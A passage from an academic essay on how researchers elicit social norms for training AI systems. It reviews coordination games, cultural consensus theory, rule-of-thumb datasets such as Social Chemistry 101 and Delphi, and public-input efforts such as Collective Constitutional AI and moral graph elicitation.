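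The same people judged the same offers on the same kind of scale, so the format can't explain the gap. Veselý's result means that a developer who pools answers about fairness with answers about appropriateness will average two different things. It doesn't separate norms from preferences, because both questions asked about the common view.

### Betting on a range of answers

A single rating can't show whether the guest was sure of it. Three newer methods, described in a review by Charness and colleagues, let respondents spread their answer over several options. Krupka and Dimant, who co-wrote the review, devised methods that it compares.

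| Method | What the respondent does | What earns money | What the researcher computes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aycinena, Bogliacino and Kimbrough | Spreads 100 tokens over the possible actions by moral worth, then predicts how ten others spread theirs on average | A closer overlap between prediction and fact gives a better chance of a prize | How much approval each action gets, and how much people expect it to get |
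| Dimant | Spreads 10 points over the actions, according to what an earlier group probably said one should do | A score that depends on the points placed on the correct option | Each respondent's expected distribution, with its average and peak |
| Schmidt | Spreads 100 tokens over the four appropriateness ratings for an action | €0.20 for each token on the rating that gets the most tokens on average | The favoured rating, and how uncertain people are about it |

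Suppose that, under Aycinena, Bogliacino and Kimbrough's method, the guest predicts that the others will give 70 tokens to leaving the slice, 20 to offering it round and 10 to taking it, and the true averages are 60, 35 and 5. The overlap is the sum of the smaller figure in each pair, which is 60 + 20 + 5 = 85 out of 100.

Dimant's payment rule is less obvious. In the version that Charness and colleagues report, the respondent earns, in dollars,

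$$0.5 + p_j - 0.5 \sum_i p_i^2$$

where *p* is the share of points on each option and *j* is the option that turns out to be correct. Suppose the guest believes there is an 80 per cent chance that the answer is "leave it" and a 20 per cent chance that it is "offer it round". If she places 8 points and 2 points accordingly, she earns 96 cents in the likelier case and 36 cents in the other, for an average of 84 cents. If she puts all 10 points on "leave it", she earns either a dollar or nothing, for an average of 80 cents. Stating her real uncertainty pays slightly better.

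That holds if she cares only about her average earnings. A cautious guest might spread her points more evenly to avoid a bad result. Under Schmidt's rule, a guest who cares only about the average should put all 100 tokens on the most likely rating, because each token earns the most there. She will spread them only if she dislikes risk, so the spread reflects both her caution and her doubt. In both cases, the researcher has to assume something about the guest's preferences to infer her belief. This concedes a real point to the reductionist, although the relevant preference concerns gambling for small sums, not cake.

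Spreading tokens over actions has another drawback. A guest who expects 60 tokens to go to leaving the slice and 40 to taking it hasn't said whether taking it is acceptable. Aycinena, Bogliacino and Kimbrough's method and Dimant's both lose the zero point between acceptable and unacceptable in this way. Schmidt's method keeps it because the tokens go on ratings. Spreading tokens does give information about uncertainty, which can be useful because Schmidt found that people comply less when they are unsure what the norm is.

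### Recovering the shared answers from agreement

Anthropologists faced a related problem when members of a community gave conflicting answers about its customs. They didn't know the correct answers, so they couldn't tell which informants to trust. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, showed that the pattern of agreement among informants can be enough to work out both the answers and which informants are reliable. Their method, cultural consensus theory, doesn't require paying informants for matching answers or asking them to guess what others think.

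For questions with two possible answers, the theory supposes that person *i* knows the group's answer to any given question with probability *D*, her competence, and otherwise guesses, with an even chance of either answer. Two people are sure to match when both know the answer. In all other cases at least one of them is guessing, and they match half the time. The expected proportion of matching answers is therefore

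$$M_{ij} = D_i D_j + \frac{1 - D_i D_j}{2} = \frac{1 + D_i D_j}{2}$$

which gives

$$D_i D_j = 2M_{ij} - 1$$

The researcher can count the matches, and with three or more people there are enough equations to find each person's competence.

Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara answer 200 yes-or-no questions about table manners. Anna and Ben match on 154 of them, Anna and Clara on 145, and Ben and Clara on 130. The proportions are 0.77, 0.725 and 0.65, so the products of their competences are 0.54, 0.45 and 0.30. Multiplying the two products that involve Anna and dividing by the third gives the square of her competence, 0.81. Her competence is therefore 0.9, Ben's is 0.6 and Clara's is 0.5.

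The next step is to work out the answers. Anna is right whenever she knows and half the time when she guesses, which comes to 95 per cent. Ben is right 80 per cent of the time and Clara 75 per cent. On the question of whether one may take the last slice without asking, Anna says no and the other two say yes. If the two answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds are 0.95 × 0.20 × 0.25 for "no" against 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.75 for "yes". That makes "no" about 61 per cent likely, so Anna outweighs the majority. (With only three people the estimates would be shaky, and real studies use more.)

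The calculation makes sense only if there is one set of answers for people to know. Ben's low score means he is badly informed about the group's manners, but it would be odd to call him badly informed because he dislikes marzipan. The theory also assumes that people answer independently and that each person's competence is the same across questions. Researchers test for a single set of answers by checking whether one pattern accounts for most of the agreement. By convention, the first factor in a factor analysis of the matches should be at least three times as large as the second. A group split into two camps with opposite manners would normally fail this test.

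However, eight people who all love chocolate would also pass this test if the questions were about chocolate. Agreement shows that a group shares answers, but we have to look at the questions to tell whether those answers are about manners or tastes. Cultural consensus theory assumes that respondents report the group's standard when they answer, so it is weaker evidence against the content claim than a paid guess about other people. It does provide a way to find the standard when some respondents know it better than others.

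### Whether the money matters

In most tests, taking payment away hardly changes people's answers, which suggests that payment isn't what makes them report the group's view. Veselý paid about half of his students for matching the most common rating and asked the other half for the most common rating without payment. The two groups' average appropriateness ratings never differed by more than 0.21 on the four-point scale, and were identical for offering nothing and offering half. Huffman, Kohno and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring social norm variation across contexts*, repeated Krupka and Weber's comparison of giving and taking with 751 Americans and found no significant effect of payment in either the coordination game or a two-stage method.

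One can read this in two ways. People may answer the question they hear, in which case asking about the common view is enough without a bonus. Or they may give their own opinion with or without the bonus. In a dictator game, both readings predict similar ratings, because most people's own views are probably close to the norm. The second reading is plausible, since Huffman and colleagues found that about half of the people in the coordination game at first misunderstood how to answer, compared with fewer than a tenth of those simply asked for a rating. Everyone had to get this right before continuing, but the initial confusion is still a concern.

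The test needs a case where people have a reason to bias their answers. Fallucchi, Fromell and Nosenzo (2026) created one in the second of the three studies in *Incentivizing social norm elicitation*, which had 5,114 participants in total. People copied out strings of letters and numbers and then learned that they had done better or worse than someone else. The researchers asked them to rate how appropriate it would be to give the better performer a bonus, and told them to match the most common rating. When matching earned nothing, people who stood to lose the bonus gave an average rating of 0.63, and people who stood to gain it gave 0.71. When matching earned £1, both groups averaged 0.67.

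So the content claim is partly true of unpaid answers. What people wanted had some influence on their reports of the norm, and payment removed it. The bias was small and appeared in only one of the two unpaid groups. But a developer who asks annotators about norms in which they have a stake, such as by asking freelance writers to rate the use of copyrighted stories, would have reason to pay for accuracy.

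The other two studies found less. Paying participants raised the share who understood the task from 57 to 60 per cent in the first study, a difference that could be chance, and from 61 to 72 per cent in the second. Fallucchi and colleagues also tested whether money makes people more tolerant of greed but found that, if anything, paid participants judged a drug company's price rise slightly more harshly. In the third study, men who were not paid for matching rated sexist behaviour much the same whether the researcher pictured on their screen was a man or a woman.

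Huffman and colleagues' last comparison poses the biggest problem for the elaborate methods. They used the ratings from each method to predict what Krupka and Weber's students had done with real money. The simplest condition, in which people rated each action directly without a bonus or guessing what others would say, gave the best predictions. Its ratings also showed a gap between giving and taking of about 0.43 points, roughly twice the gap in the paid coordination game. Huffman and colleagues suggest that people who are unsure what others will say may rely on the sums of money and neglect how the dictator came by them.

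The advantage in prediction was narrow, and Charness and colleagues report a comparison by Aycinena, Bogliacino and Kimbrough in which the coordination game predicted behaviour best. The direct ratings were also not purely personal, since the instructions defined "socially appropriate" as what most people would agree was correct or ethical. Huffman and colleagues warn against relying on direct ratings where norms are controversial, because people's own views are then more likely to differ from the common one. For settled norms, though, a reductionist can fairly say that a developer would lose little by just asking people for their judgment.

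### Agreement where there is no norm

The coordination game pays respondents for matching each other's answers, whether or not those answers reflect the norm. If respondents expect each other to tick the top box, they can all tick it and collect the money. Each is trying to guess what the others will guess, so the researcher has to hope that the norm is the focal point, game theorists' term for the most obvious answer to converge on.

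Researchers have tested whether rival focal points distort respondents' answers. In *The coordinating power of social norms*, Fallucchi and Nosenzo (2022) put smiling and frowning faces next to some of the ratings in experiments with more than 3,000 people. The method held up, especially where it was clear what counted as appropriate. In an earlier version of the paper, Fallucchi and Nosenzo (2020) said more directly that the method is more vulnerable where there is less consensus about the norm. Charness and colleagues add that the distortion from rival focal points did not reappear in a second study, and that others found none when the focal point was a relevant law or information about what people do. Fallucchi and colleagues added a sentence to a vignette saying that it is considered "very socially appropriate" to ignore beggars. Participants with money at stake were no more inclined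 to follow it than those without.

The evidence is therefore fairly good that the coordination game detects a norm when there is one. It is less clear what the game detects when there isn't, and the two-step method has more trouble with this case. Suppose the researcher asks which of four identical mugs a guest should take. Nobody cares, but everyone has to answer, and most people say the nearest one and guess that the others did too. The method then finds a shared normative expectation even though all the options are normatively neutral, which Charness and colleagues call a false positive.

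Rating every option separately helps, because if respondents rate all four mugs very appropriate, no mug is required or forbidden. Charness and colleagues say the coordination game produces few false positives, and they cite evidence that respondents may use a neutral rating to express real neutrality, contrary to Krupka and Weber's fear. False positives don't support the content claim, because a mistaken rule about mugs isn't a preference about mugs either. But they weaken the claim that these methods measure norms, and a developer who trained an assistant on data containing them would be teaching it to correct people for breaking a rule that nobody has.

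### Several norms at once

An average rating can also describe a view that hardly anyone holds. In Krupka and Weber's standard game, 43 per cent of respondents rated giving away all $10 "very appropriate" and 26 per cent rated it "very inappropriate", but the average was 0.18, which looks like mild approval. Some respondents may have been applying a norm of generosity and others a norm against showing off, or they may have been applying one norm and disagreed about how others would interpret it. The average can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

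Charness and colleagues describe a norm-drawing task that Panizza and colleagues devised to separate such cases. Respondents draw a profile for each norm they think exists in a population, marking every action as appropriate, inappropriate or neither. Then they estimate how many people out of 100 would endorse each profile. Their chance of winning a prize increases as their estimates get closer to the other respondents' average estimates. For example, a guest might draw one profile in which nobody may take the last slice and estimate that 60 people would endorse it, then draw another in which anybody may take it after offering it to the others and estimate 40. In a dictator game and a similar game about dividing money, respondents drew between four and five profiles on average.

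That is a surprisingly large number for such simple games, though it may be inflated, since people given a blank page tend to fill it. But Charness and colleagues cite a separate study by Kimbrough and colleagues, which used repeated ratings from the same people and also found several norms in the dictator game. If even dividing $10 has no single norm, a question about what "most people" find appropriate will often have no single answer for a developer to learn. The respondents may still be reporting beliefs about a group, as the economists maintain, but they may have different groups in mind.

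Charness and colleagues cite two studies in which people with different social identities, such as Republicans and Democrats, drew on their own group's norms only if the researcher had first made that identity salient. Our guest could take "most people" to mean the eight friends, Germans in general or the other people taking the survey, and she might well give a different answer for each.

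## The case that people can write norms down: rule-of-thumb datasets

The economists' methods give respondents a set of actions to judge, and usually a scale to judge them on. Researchers in computational linguistics instead showed people an everyday situation and asked them to write down the rule that applies to it. If our guest writes "It's rude to take the last slice without offering it round", she has decided, without a list of options, which action matters, what would excuse it and what is wrong with it. This directly challenges the format claim, unless one treats her sentence as a choice among all the sentences she could have written.

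Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) built the best-known collection of such rules, *Social Chemistry 101*. They wanted to record people's judgments about conduct without prescribing any, and they needed enough to train a language model.

### From a headline to a rule

Forbes and colleagues first gathered about 104,000 situations, each described in a sentence or a headline. In one, a person is banning an ex from a Spotify account, and in another, a person is pretending to hate pickles so that a partner can have them. About 32,000 are titles of posts on a Reddit forum for confessions, and 30,000 come from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Another 30,000 are sentences from a collection of short everyday stories, and 12,000 are headlines from the American advice column Dear Abby.

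Crowdworkers, whom researchers pay to do small tasks online, then wrote one to five rules of thumb for each situation. The instructions told them to explain the basics of good and bad behaviour as if to a five-year-old. Each rule had to contain an action and a judgment of it, make sense on its own, and apply to other situations. If the situation is that someone didn't tip a cashier last Tuesday, "Not tipping a cashier last Tuesday is rude" is too specific and "It's rude to be cheap" is too vague. Forbes and colleagues give "It's usually OK not to tip cashiers in retail or grocery stores" as an example of a good rule.

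The workers wrote 292,000 rules averaging ten words, about 260,000 of them unique. The rules cover more actions than a questionnaire writer would have thought to ask about. They also show what people consider when they judge a situation. For a post about withdrawing a wedding invitation from a friend, one rule is that whoever pays for a celebration may invite whom they like, and another is that it is tacky to uninvite someone. A rating of "withdrawing the invitation" would have recorded how bad people thought it was, but neither of these reasons.

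The writers had to include a judgment such as "rude", "okay" or "expected" in every rule, and a reductionist can point out that these words are close to points on a scale. That seems right, but the writers also had to supply the action being judged and often a condition.

### Where the ratings come back

Next, workers broke each rule down into 12 attributes, usually for rules that someone else had written. Some attributes connect the rule to the situation, such as which person in it should follow the rule. Others record whether the action is legal, or whether the rule concerns morality, social norms, advice or just how things are ("It is nice to be tall"). Forbes and colleagues collected 365,000 of these breakdowns, with more than 4.5 million annotations in total. Workers chose most of the annotations from fixed lists, and three of the attributes are rating scales.

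| Attribute | What the worker has to say | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Moral judgment | Which point best matches the judgment in the rule | Very bad to very good |
| Anticipated agreement | What portion of people probably agree | Almost no one to over 90 per cent |
| Cultural pressure | How much pressure the worker, or people the worker knows, feel about the action | Strong pressure against to strong pressure for |

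A developer could do without the first scale. Workers had to use it to record the writer's judgment even if they disagreed, so a program could in principle recover the same information from the sentence.

Anticipated agreement is different because the sentence doesn't contain it. "It's okay to have an abortion" and "It's okay to try again when you fail" have the same form, but Forbes and colleagues use the first to illustrate agreement of about 50 per cent and the second to illustrate a common belief. A developer with only the sentences would have no sign that one of them divides people. To separate shared norms from opinions, the developer needs the anticipated-agreement rating or something like it.

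Cultural pressure also adds information that moral judgment doesn't capture. Forbes and colleagues found that workers judged some actions good or bad but felt no pressure about them, and felt strong pressure to do or avoid some morally neutral actions. Someone might think it admirable to give the last slice to the host's grandmother without feeling that anyone expects it.

People can write rules without ratings, but Forbes and colleagues used ratings to find out which rules are widely shared. This restores some support for the format claim. It gives less support to the content claim, because estimates of agreement are beliefs about other people.

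Forbes and colleagues trained several language models on the data. Given a new situation, the models wrote rules that human judges mostly found relevant. T5 wrote the most relevant rules, which averaged 2.78 on a scale from 1 to 3, compared with 1.25 for rules picked at random. The models did worse when the researchers also specified the attributes the rule should have. The largest model, GPT-2 XL, controlled how widely people would be expected to agree with a rule no better than random selection did. It scored 0.38 on a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, and rules picked at random scored 0.41. These models are very old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

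### Consequences and disagreement

A rule of thumb doesn't include the consequences of breaking it, so Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues (2020) asked crowdworkers to add them in *Moral Stories*. Each worker chose one of three rules from Social Chemistry 101 and wrote a seven-sentence story around it. The sentences describe the norm, the situation, what a person wants, a way to get it while following the norm, the consequence of doing so, a way to get it while breaking the norm, and the consequence of that. The collection has 12,000 stories.

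Emelin and colleagues left out controversial and value-neutral rules and used only rules categorized as morality or social norms. They therefore relied on labels that workers had picked from a list before anyone wrote a story.

They then tested whether a language model could use the written norm. Given only the action, the model classified it as moral or immoral with 79 to 84 per cent accuracy, depending on the test set. Adding the norm raised this to between 87 and 92 per cent. Adding the consequences as well raised it to 99 per cent, but workers had tended to give good actions happy endings, so the model only had to recognise those. A reductionist could turn each story into comparison data, since it contains a better and a worse action, but that would leave out the norm, which had improved the model's accuracy.

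*Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) studies disagreement, using 32,766 full posts from "Am I the Asshole?" and 626,714 votes from people who had commented on them. Voters say that the post's author is in the wrong, the other person is, everybody is, nobody is, or they need more information. The dataset keeps the whole distribution of votes for each post instead of only the winning verdict.

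They also changed the model to predict how likely each possible split of opinion in the community is. Ordinarily, a prediction of 50 per cent can reflect either uncertainty about what the community thinks or confidence that it is evenly split. The change lets a developer tell these cases apart. In the first case, an assistant advising our guest should probably ask about the household, while in the second it could tell her that people disagree about the last slice.

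Lourie and colleagues' models did poorly on the full posts. The best scored about 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.49 for people and an estimated ceiling of 0.71. The models did much better on a second dataset of 10,000 pairs of short actions, where crowdworkers had picked the less ethical action in each pair. The best model scored 0.78 there, and people scored 0.80. Lourie and colleagues suggest that complicated stories were harder for the models than basic ethical judgments.

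Scruples supports the reductionist more than the other datasets do. Its second part is ordinary comparison data, and its votes are choices from five options. A program extracted the votes from written comments by searching only for abbreviations such as "NTA" (the author is not in the wrong), so the scores leave out any reasons the commenters gave.

### A model that answers, and the scope of a sentence

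Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained a model called Delphi on 1.7 million judgments compiled from these three datasets and others. Users could describe any action and get a verdict. Delphi labelled "killing a bear" wrong, "killing a bear to save a child" okay, and "killing a bear to please a child" wrong. It gave the correct judgment for 92.8 per cent of unseen examples from the data, compared with 60.2 per cent for GPT-3. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so the gap is not evidence about current models.

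The public sent Delphi more than four million queries. Other researchers then used it to steer software agents in text-based games towards social norms and to detect unsafe dialogue. A journal version of the work appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) raised several objections in *A Word on Machine Ethics*. One is that a short sentence doesn't settle what kind of judgment it expresses. The answer to "Should I do my homework?" may depend on whether the person is asking about her desires, her goals or the rules. Delphi's verdict on drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "It's bad", which is medical advice, while its verdict that Mormons shouldn't drink coffee presumably reflects a religious rule. "You shouldn't take the last slice" could likewise mean that taking it would be rude, that the guest is on a diet or that the cake has nuts in it.

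This objection also supports the reductionist, because readers can't tell from the word "should" whether a writer is reporting a norm or a desire. Forbes and colleagues' category labels partly solve this by separating norms from advice, but workers again have to pick those labels from a list.

Talat and colleagues also object that Delphi receives no context beyond the text. Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *NormBank*, tried to supply that context by reversing the usual procedure. They gave workers a behaviour and a setting and asked when the behaviour would be expected, okay or unexpected. Spitting at a dentist's office, for example, is unexpected if the person is the dentist, or a patient who is checking in. Conditions can also interact. A waiter may drink soda, and people may usually drink soda while working, but a waiter may not drink soda while working. NormBank contains 155,000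 norms. Delphi treated yelling as inappropriate, while NormBank lists it as acceptable when riding a roller coaster.

Making the scope explicit brought back the fixed options. Workers mostly selected conditions from drop-down menus, though they could add their own. About 94 per cent of the conditions fit the researchers' scheme, and 69 per cent use a value that was already on a menu. The three labels are also less clear than they look. "Expected" covers both what duty requires and what is very likely to happen, so it combines normative and empirical expectations. If everyone expects the host's brother to take the last slice, this label doesn't show whether they think he should take it.

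People also still disagreed when given the additional context. Independent evaluators judged only about half of a sample of NormBank's annotations fully correct. Ziems and colleagues attribute disagreements to differences in what people know and believe. For example, one worker marked honouring ancestors as normal for Cambodians at Cambodian New Year, while another, who didn't know the custom, marked it as unexpected. Ziems and colleagues accept that nobody could list every possible condition.

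Written rules leave many cases open, but comparisons share this weakness. If an annotator picks the reply that tells a guest to offer the last slice round before taking it, the developer has to guess which feature of the situation mattered to her. The rule "It's rude to take the last slice without offering it round" at least identifies the action and one exception.

Talat and colleagues' broader complaint is that Delphi turns description into prescription. A record of what people think will naturally include conflicting judgments, but in a guide to what one ought to do they are contradictions, and averaging them is no substitute for debate. Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as only the bottom-up part of a method they take from John Rawls, in which people revise their judgments and general principles in light of each other. Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive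 for Machine Ethics*, separates the question of what a population thinks should be done from the question of what the system itself should conclude. Olson argues that a system that learns only from what people say will get the second question right only if it is lucky with its data, so it also needs basic moral principles. That is a good argument against treating Delphi as a moral authority, but it doesn't show that written rules fail to record norms, because recording norms only requires answering the first question.

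### Whose rules they are

If our guest thinks the rule about the last slice is silly and writes "It's okay to take the last slice", she is stating her personal normative belief in the form of a norm. Forbes and colleagues told workers that rules should describe cultural expectations, but didn't pay them for getting those expectations right.

Another worker estimates how many people agree with each rule, so an eccentric rule should get a low rating. This check works only if the second worker is thinking about other people. But Forbes and colleagues' instructions also let workers use the agreement rating to mark their own disagreement with a rule, so a low rating can mean either that few people agree with the rule or that the worker doesn't.

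The ratings also depend on who gives them. Forbes and colleagues had 50 workers label each of 400 rules and found that women, people in more urban areas and people in states that vote Democratic tended to estimate that more people agreed with a rule, though the effects were small. A developer could improve the check by using Bicchieri and Xiao's two-step method instead.

A larger problem is that 137 workers did all the work on Social Chemistry 101. If all of them wrote rules, they averaged more than 2,000 each. Of these workers, 89 per cent identified as white and 94 per cent had lived in the United States for at least ten years. The situations are skewed too, because Reddit's users are younger and more often male than the general population, as Talat and colleagues note. The rules may therefore be a poor guide to table manners among our guest's friends in Germany.

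Forbes and colleagues reply that they set out to study English-speaking cultures in North America and leave extending the method to other places for future research. As in cultural consensus theory, informants needn't be a representative sample if they know the group's rules, but 137 informants can't know the manners of every group in North America. Another remedy is to let a group write its own rules together, which also gives its members a chance to object.

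*How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) uses the 400 rules to compare language models' judgments with those of people of different genders, ages and incomes. The public dataset doesn't include these details about the workers, so the researchers had to get them from its creators. The comparison depends on the ratings, because a researcher with 50 ratings of the same rule can see whether a model is closer to younger or to older workers. If the workers had written 50 sentences in their own words instead, the researcher would first have to decide which sentences mean the same thing.

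### Advice from a radio panel

Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* that predefined answers leave out conditions that matter. For instance, Danes generally avoid small talk on public transport, but it is fine if the train is late. The paper's source is *Sara og Monopolet*, a Danish radio programme on which a panel, usually of three guests, discusses listeners' dilemmas. In one, a listener whose wife almost never takes off her headphones, even when the family is together, asks whether he may set a limit.

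The dataset contains 3,023 dilemmas from 347 episodes. Software transcribed the programmes, and language models extracted each dilemma and the solutions the panel discussed. Every solution is marked as advised or not advised, so "Do not buy this apple" is recorded as "Buy this apple" and marked not advised. On average, a dilemma has 6.7 advised solutions and 1.4 that the panel advised against.

Kostiuk and colleagues then gave the dilemmas to several chatbots and extracted solutions from their replies in the same way. Another language model, Gemma 3, decided whether each of a chatbot's solutions matched one of the panel's. To match, they had to involve the same actions in the same order, under the same conditions and with the same people. If *A* is the number of matched pairs on which the chatbot and the panel give the same advice, and *C* the number on which they give opposite advice, the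 two measures of agreement are

$$\text{stated agreement} = \frac{A}{S_{\text{chatbot}} + S_{\text{panel}}} \qquad \text{explicit agreement} = \frac{A}{A + C}$$

where *S* is the number of solutions on each side. Suppose the panel advises offering the slice round, advises leaving it, and advises against taking it without asking. A chatbot advises offering it round, asking the host, and taking it without asking. They agree on one matched solution and conflict on another, so explicit agreement is 1/2, stated agreement is 1/6 and the average is about 0.33.

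| Model | Average of the two measures |
|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.568 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.522 |
| GPT-5 | 0.521 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.516 |
| Odin Large | 0.484 |

The middle three were statistically indistinguishable. The scores look low partly because of the formula. If each solution has only one match, even two identical lists have a stated agreement of 0.5, so their average is 0.75. Long replies also lower stated agreement, because every unmatched solution adds to the total. That may help explain why Mistral Small came first, since it tended to give shorter and vaguer advice than the larger Mistral model.

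It is also unclear how far the panel's advice represents Danish norms. Kostiuk and colleagues value the panel as a source of broad consensus, but they pool the guests' solutions, so a solution can enter the list without every guest's support. They acknowledge that guests may avoid controversial opinions on air and that the programme may favour entertaining dilemmas. Guests also give their own advice, which may differ from what they think most Danes would say.

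To match solutions, Gemma 3 classifies each pair of sentences as recommending the same thing or not. This takes judgment, since a pair such as "Offer it round before you take it" and "Take it if nobody else wants it" could reasonably go either way. Human annotators checked 1,095 pairs and found problems in 4.2 per cent of them. That is reassuring about single matches, but Kostiuk and colleagues didn't test whether the final scores correspond to people's own judgments of how well a chatbot's advice fits Danish norms. Gemma 3 was also one of the models they scored.

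A reductionist can therefore say that the choices have only moved from the respondent to the scorer. That is true, but the scorer's choices are about what sentences mean. The scorer can decide whether two pieces of advice are the same without having any preference about cake or knowing what Danes think of people who take the last slice.

Gemma 3 is instructed to ignore motives when it matches solutions, which creates a problem for anyone trying to learn norms. Buying an apple to feel better counts as the same solution as buying one just to have one. "Leave the slice, because the others would mind" would then match "Leave the slice, because you'll feel sick", although only the first reason relates to a norm.

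## The case that groups can agree on rules for AI

One person writes each rule in the rule-of-thumb datasets. Other workers may estimate how many people agree with it, but nobody argues with the writer. Several research groups have tried to get people to settle on rules for AI systems together. They hope a group can produce a rule that its members have discussed and accept, which no collection of individual comparisons contains.

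Suppose the eight friends discuss who should get the last slice. Asked separately beforehand, five would have said to leave it and three to offer it round before taking it. The cook says she hates always having to throw the slice away, and one guest admits he is too shy to speak up when food is offered round. They agree that the cook should decide who gets it. None of them had thought of this rule before the discussion, so a developer couldn't have found it by asking them to choose between the two original rules. Because everyone heard everyone else agree, the friends now share the belief that makes the rule a social norm.

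The philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that deliberation lets the better argument prevail over coercion and bargaining power, as Anthis, Burke and colleagues recount in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026). According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the public can debate a model's values more easily when the developer trains it on written principles, because principles are simpler to understand than RLHF. But every process that researchers have built so far for groups to agree on AI rules uses votes, ratings or comparisons, and some of these processes involve little discussion.

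### A constitution assembled from votes

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, developed a training method called Constitutional AI. The developer writes a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model uses it to judge which of two outputs is better, a judgment that human annotators make in RLHF. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) had the public supply the principles rather than the developer. Anthropic ran the project with the Collective Intelligence Project.

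The researchers recruited 1,002 adults who were representative of the US population in age, gender, income and region, and screened out people who had never come across generative AI. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own for others to vote on. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements, and participants normally had to cast 30 votes before they could add any. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

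The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and demands that a constitution can't meet, such as that the AI should report illegal activity. This left 275 statements. A program sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted, and gave each statement *s* a score called group-aware consensus:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

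The program estimates the share of each group *g* that agrees with the statement and multiplies the shares together. Suppose one group is twice as large as the other, and 95 per cent of the large group but only 30 per cent of the small one agree with a statement. The statement scores only 0.29, even though about 73 per cent of all participants agree with it. The cut-off for the constitution was 0.723, which a statement could reach with about 85 per cent support in both groups. The researchers chose that cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 separate ideas, as many as Anthropic's own.

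Finally, they merged similar statements and reworded each one as an instruction for comparing outputs. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". This rewording can remove the zero point, because following an instruction to choose the less offensive of two responses means choosing one even when both are unacceptable.

Participants deliberated less than the word "collective" suggests. Polis has no reply function, so a participant who disagreed with a statement could only vote against it or write another one. Participants also did not approve the finished list. In the process that Huang and colleagues describe, the researchers went straight from rewording the statements to training the model.

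Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one based on public input and the other written by Anthropic. The models did equally well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and people who talked to both found little difference in helpfulness or harmlessness. The public model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test for social stereotypes. Its opinions were slightly less similar to those of every US political group than the other model's were, probably because it declined more often to give an opinion. When a user complained about somebody with too many items in the express checkout, the public model suggested assuming good intentions, while the other model declined to judge the shopper.

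So a different constitution produced a somewhat different model, though Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether either model followed its principles. They also left the models to resolve conflicts between principles. A comparison with a model trained on the same 1,002 people's choices between outputs would have helped test the measurement objection, but they did not train one.

### Asking which value is wiser

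In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) criticize Polis because people who vote for the same statement, such as "The AI should always do the right thing", may not mean the same thing by it. They also reject picking the most popular values or averaging them. People often disagree because their circumstances differ, and an average discards what each person knows about their own. People's values also improve as they learn, so holding everyone to the average would impede that improvement.

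Their alternative is moral graph elicitation. They tried it with a representative sample of 500 Americans, using three divisive questions a user might ask a chatbot, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. OpenAI funded the trial, according to *OpenAI x DFT*, an early report on it.

The process begins with an interview in which a chatbot asks the participant what the AI should consider in answering the user. If she offers a slogan, the chatbot asks about choices she has made and what she paid attention to in making them. It drops anything that was merely a means to an end. If she were choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend, whether the place is open would be a means, but she might value a place quiet enough for an intimate talk. The chatbot writes up what remains as a "values card". A vague word like "honesty" can turn into several cards, since to one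 person it means admitting the limits of the evidence and to another it means saying what feels true even when that is hard.

Participants then see two cards for the same situation and say which is wiser. A person considers value B wiser than value A if, once they have learned to choose by B, they no longer need A in that situation, because B makes clear what mattered about A or balances it against something else. At the dinner, one guest might look for signs that the host wants the plate empty, and another might look for who has eaten least. Both might consider a third guest's value, finding out discreetly who would really enjoy the slice, wiser than their own. The moral graph collects these judgments, each linking two cards in a given situation.

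These links are comparison data, so the format claim holds for the second half of the process. The content claim holds less well, because a participant can judge someone else's value wiser than the one she started with. But Klingefjord and colleagues distinguish the values they collect from both norms and preferences. A moral graph contains participants' considered personal normative beliefs but doesn't show what they expect of each other.

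Afterwards, 89 per cent of the participants felt well represented, and 89 per cent thought the final graph was fair, even if others had not voted their value the wisest. Values from women who had sought advice about abortion were among the highest ranked, although the researchers had not named any experts in advance. Ranking values by how many people held them would probably have placed these much lower. Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model to future work, so the trial did not test whether a moral graph would make an AI system behave differently.

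The Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues presented in 2024, comes closer to the friends' discussion. Participants write their opinions, the system drafts statements for the whole group, and the participants criticise the drafts. The opinions and criticisms are text, but participants also make comparisons when they judge the drafts. Anthis and colleagues report that participants often prefer the resulting statements to ones written by human mediators. This suggests that a language model can express a group's common ground well, though people may like a statement without accepting it as a rule.

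### Judging a rule and predicting what it will do

In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) say that someone who judges a rule for AI both predicts its effects and approves or disapproves of them. They call this mixture "normative-empirical conflation". Better wording can't remove this drawback of voting on rules.

Their example is Alice, who judges a chatbot's replies to a user in a health crisis and wants the user to survive. Suppose she and Bob vote on a rule that the chatbot must tell such users to call an ambulance before it says anything else. Both think 60 per cent of the users would survive without the rule. Alice predicts that the rule would raise this to 70 per cent, so she votes for it. Bob predicts that it would lower survival to 50 per cent by frightening some users into closing the chat, so he votes against it. A developer would record a disagreement about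 values, although Alice and Bob both want the users to survive.

One can write person *i*'s approval of a rule *r* as an expected value:

$$A_i(r) = \sum_{o} P_i(o \mid r)\, V_i(o)$$

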